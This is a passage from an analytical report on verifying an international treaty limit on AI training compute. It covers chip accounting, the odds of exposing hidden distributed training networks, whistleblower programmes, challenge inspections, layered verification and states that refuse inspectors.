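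A significant quantity would be harder to set for chips than for plutonium, where it is 8 kg, because the number of chips depends on the training limit and the time available. Over two years in one cluster, about 200 H100s can perform 10^25 FLOP and about 20 can perform 10^24. The number would also shrink as algorithms improved, from 200 chips to about 22 after two years if the compute needed fell to a third each year.

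Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that perhaps a million chips would still be unaccounted for worldwide after investigators had traced as many as possible to their owners. If each were as fast as an H100, they would make up about 5,000 significant quantities of 200 chips each.

Timing is more favourable to inspectors. The IAEA decides how often to check material partly by how fast someone could turn it into weapon parts, which takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. If 200 chips were missing, they would need two years to train a forbidden model, so a yearly count would leave time to investigate. With 5,000 missing chips, training would take less than a month. Only large stocks therefore need almost continuous monitoring.

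### The chance of exposing a hidden network

Suppose a hidden network has N sites, and each has the same chance, p, of exposure during the run. If the sites' chances are independent, the probability that all of them escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the probability that someone exposes at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table applies this to the networks that Rahman found cheapest for 10^25 FLOP (34 sites) and 10^26 FLOP (about 4,700).

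| Chance of exposure per site | 34 sites | 4,700 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.3% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 99% |
| 1% | 29% | Almost certain |
| 5% | 83% | Almost certain |

The smaller network, of 34 sites, has an even chance of being exposed if each site has a 2 per cent chance of exposure. For the larger one, a chance of about 1 in 6,800 per site is enough. A network of thousands of sites therefore looks very hard to keep secret, even if inspectors are poor at finding any particular site, but the smaller network might well go undetected.

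Nobody has measured p, however, and, as with satellite searches, the sites' chances of exposure are probably not independent, since one operator would probably use the same suppliers and staff throughout. Suppose the operator is equally likely to be careless, giving each site a 10 per cent chance of exposure, or careful, giving each a 0.1 per cent chance. The average chance per site is about 5 per cent, from which the formula would give an 83 per cent chance of exposing the 34-site network. The true figure is 50 per cent, because exposure is 97 per cent likely if the operator is careless but only 3 per cent likely if the operator is careful. If careful operators were completely undetectable, the chance would stay at about 50 per cent even for thousands of sites.

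Shared staff and suppliers also help inspectors, because one talkative technician or one reseller's invoices could expose several sites at once. Such links between sites make the first discovery less likely but potentially much more informative.

#### What one site proves

Finding a site does not prove a violation, because even the strictest proposal lets anyone own 16 H100-equivalents without registering them. If a state had 300 lawful clusters of that size and 34 that belonged to a hidden network, a cluster that inspectors found at random would have only about a 1 in 10 chance of being part of the network. To prove a violation, they would need further evidence, such as records of data exchanged with other sites, training software, or a purchase that matched a gap in the chip accounts.

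Rahman thinks inspecting a single site can yield evidence that exposes the other sites. But training runs that use newer methods continue when a site drops out, so Rahman advises inspectors to coordinate their visits across a suspected network instead of raiding sites one at a time. Closing the first site immediately would warn the operator and barely slow the run.

An operator can also explain away one find more easily than several. With a 1 per cent chance of exposure per site, a network of 4,700 sites would produce 47 exposures on average, while the 34-site network would produce one in three such runs. Dozens of unregistered clusters with the same equipment would be strong evidence even if each owner had an innocent explanation.

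### Insiders, money and surprise inspections

The chance of exposure depends partly on how many people know about the network and who sells it equipment. The next table gives Rahman's ratings of six countermeasures. "Burden" means how much a countermeasure would burden people who are not training anything in secret. The last column lists what an honest state would have to accept, which goes beyond Rahman's assessment.

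| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden | What an honest state accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Others know its chips, their owners and roughly where they are |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Its citizens may report to foreigners, sometimes wrongly |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | A few more owners must register |
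| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Foreigners may enter buildings at short notice |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium | Others see who exchanges data with whom |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | Slow internet connections for everyone |

Rahman does not rate any measure as highly effective against a state. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results, but they are plausible because a government can exempt its own sites from domestic rules and punish whistleblowers.

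#### Whistleblowers

A hidden network needs people to buy, install and repair its equipment, and any of them could report it. Rahman considers distributed runs especially exposed to this risk, whereas a small team in one secure building could run a single cluster. MIRI says a network of tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, would be impossible to keep secret.

That argument works for the largest networks but not for the smaller ones that Rahman modelled later. A network of 34 sites with 16 chips each would have about 70 servers in total, which a small staff could maintain. If 20 people knew the purpose and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it during the run, the chance of at least one report would be 18 per cent. With 1,000 people, a report would be almost certain.

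Rahman proposes rewarding and protecting people who report unauthorised training runs, using a programme run by the American securities regulator as a model. That programme pays people who report fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate had passed by May 2026, would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

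Informants could not be rewarded with a share of the penalty if the offending government refused to pay it. Treaty partners would have to fund the rewards themselves and offer informants asylum, because a programme run from abroad cannot protect someone still living under that government. Scher and colleagues nevertheless think international verification gains most from whistleblowers, who can tell foreign inspectors things they could not otherwise learn. They also expect people to come forward, since states would probably sign such a strict agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread.

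Scher and Thiergart would add staff interviews, which inspectors can use to test almost any claim, including claims about how a developer trained a model. Interviews are more intrusive than a reporting line because inspectors choose whom to question. An engineer with nothing to hide might still reveal trade secrets or worry that their employer will suspect a leak.

#### Financial and procurement intelligence

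Investigators can also trace spending. The largest networks that Rahman modelled would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and Rahman thinks private companies in market economies could not easily hide purchases of that size. Regulators could look for split chip orders, as banks already do for split payments.

This evidence is much weaker at the lower limits. Even the 34-site network would cost only $31 million, which a government could hide in almost any budget. Financial investigators abroad may therefore learn more from sellers than from the state's own accounts. Scher and colleagues would also monitor repair shops, smuggling networks and informal resellers, because people could gather chips from all three into unmonitored clusters.

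Rahman recommends this kind of intelligence but does not rate it. It would be unobtrusive for most honest states, because investigators would mainly examine sellers' records. But honest buyers would lose some privacy, and states would have to trust that nobody was using the records to spy on their companies.

#### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site that inspectors suspect. Under MIRI's proposal, the United States and China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. As a precedent, Rahman cites the inspections that the United States and Russia agreed to allow at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011. Those inspections were part of a treaty between two equal powers and covered bases that each had declared. They show that rivals can accept short-notice visits, but not that a small state would let either power search anywhere.

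Rahman's description of the burden as "low" seems right for the public, most of whom would never meet an inspector. A government may disagree, because the openness needed to prove compliance may make a state feel less safe. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security trade-off, and they advise states to keep AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. That would spare an honest state many intrusions at its declared data centres, but partners who suspected a hidden cluster in a military base would still want to inspect it.

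How often inspectors would want to enter buildings depends on the training limit. A single hidden cluster that reaches 10^26 FLOP in two years needs 3 to 4 MW. A small state has few buildings that use that much power, so inspectors could check only those. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they could suspect almost any office, because a 16-chip cluster uses about as much electricity as 25 homes.

### Layers of evidence

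No single measure is reliable, so both of the main studies of AI verification recommend combining several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers and intelligence services.

Several independent checks can together give strong assurance, even if each would often miss a real run. Suppose the partners initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is hiding a run. If four independent checks, each with a 45 per cent chance of catching a real run, all find nothing, the chance that the state is hiding one falls to about 1 per cent. A single check would have to be 91 per cent reliable to do the same. But if the government could defeat three of the four by controlling its customs service, telecoms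 companies and police, the chance would still be about 6 per cent.

Undeclared sites weaken the six layers in a similar way. The three chip-based layers work only on chips that inspectors can reach or that report back by themselves, so finding a hidden site depends mostly on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that extremely decentralised training on thousands of consumer devices would undermine all three chip-based layers if it became highly effective. To find undeclared clusters, the paper proposes inspections, satellite images and open sources such as social media posts. It also suggests comparing a data centre's plans with the finished building to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants.

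Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral methods, which work without the state's help, from cooperative ones, in which the state helps prove its case. They think satellites and intelligence services can reveal the broad shape of a state's computing and power infrastructure but can't reliably reveal what its machines are doing. To check this, they propose purpose-built monitoring hardware in data centres and a jointly checked data centre that can test the state's claims without revealing its secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort.

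This plan would be most intrusive during installation, when an honest state would have to let others inspect the design of the monitoring equipment and put the equipment in its data centres. After that, inspectors would not need to see the state's models or its users' data. The plan includes small data centres, but the equipment can monitor only those where it is installed.

Adding checks also increases false alarms. If four checks each independently flagged 5 per cent of honest states every year, about 19 per cent of honest states, or 35 out of 190, would face at least one false alarm a year. The IAEA follows up anomalies and inconsistencies before it draws a conclusion. An AI inspectorate would need to do the same, first questioning the state and perhaps visiting it before making a public finding.

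### When inspectors cannot get in

All cooperative checks fail if the state refuses them. Iran has not let the IAEA inspect an enrichment plant or see its design plans, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The refusal makes others suspicious but does not tell them what is inside the plant. For 2025, the agency drew no conclusion about material that Iran had previously declared at several plants.

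Ukraine also did not get the broader conclusion for 2025, but for a very different reason. The war prevents inspectors from checking some of the material Ukraine has declared. The country continued to cooperate, and the agency found nothing that raised a proliferation concern.

An AI agreement would need to distinguish these cases. If inspectors could report only "compliant" or "in violation", they would have to accuse states like Ukraine or clear states like Iran. A third finding, that they cannot tell, would be more honest, and the agreement could set its consequences in advance. For a state that makes no chips, partners could suspend chip sales until inspectors could finish their work. The partners would have to make exceptions for a state that wanted to let inspectors in but could not.
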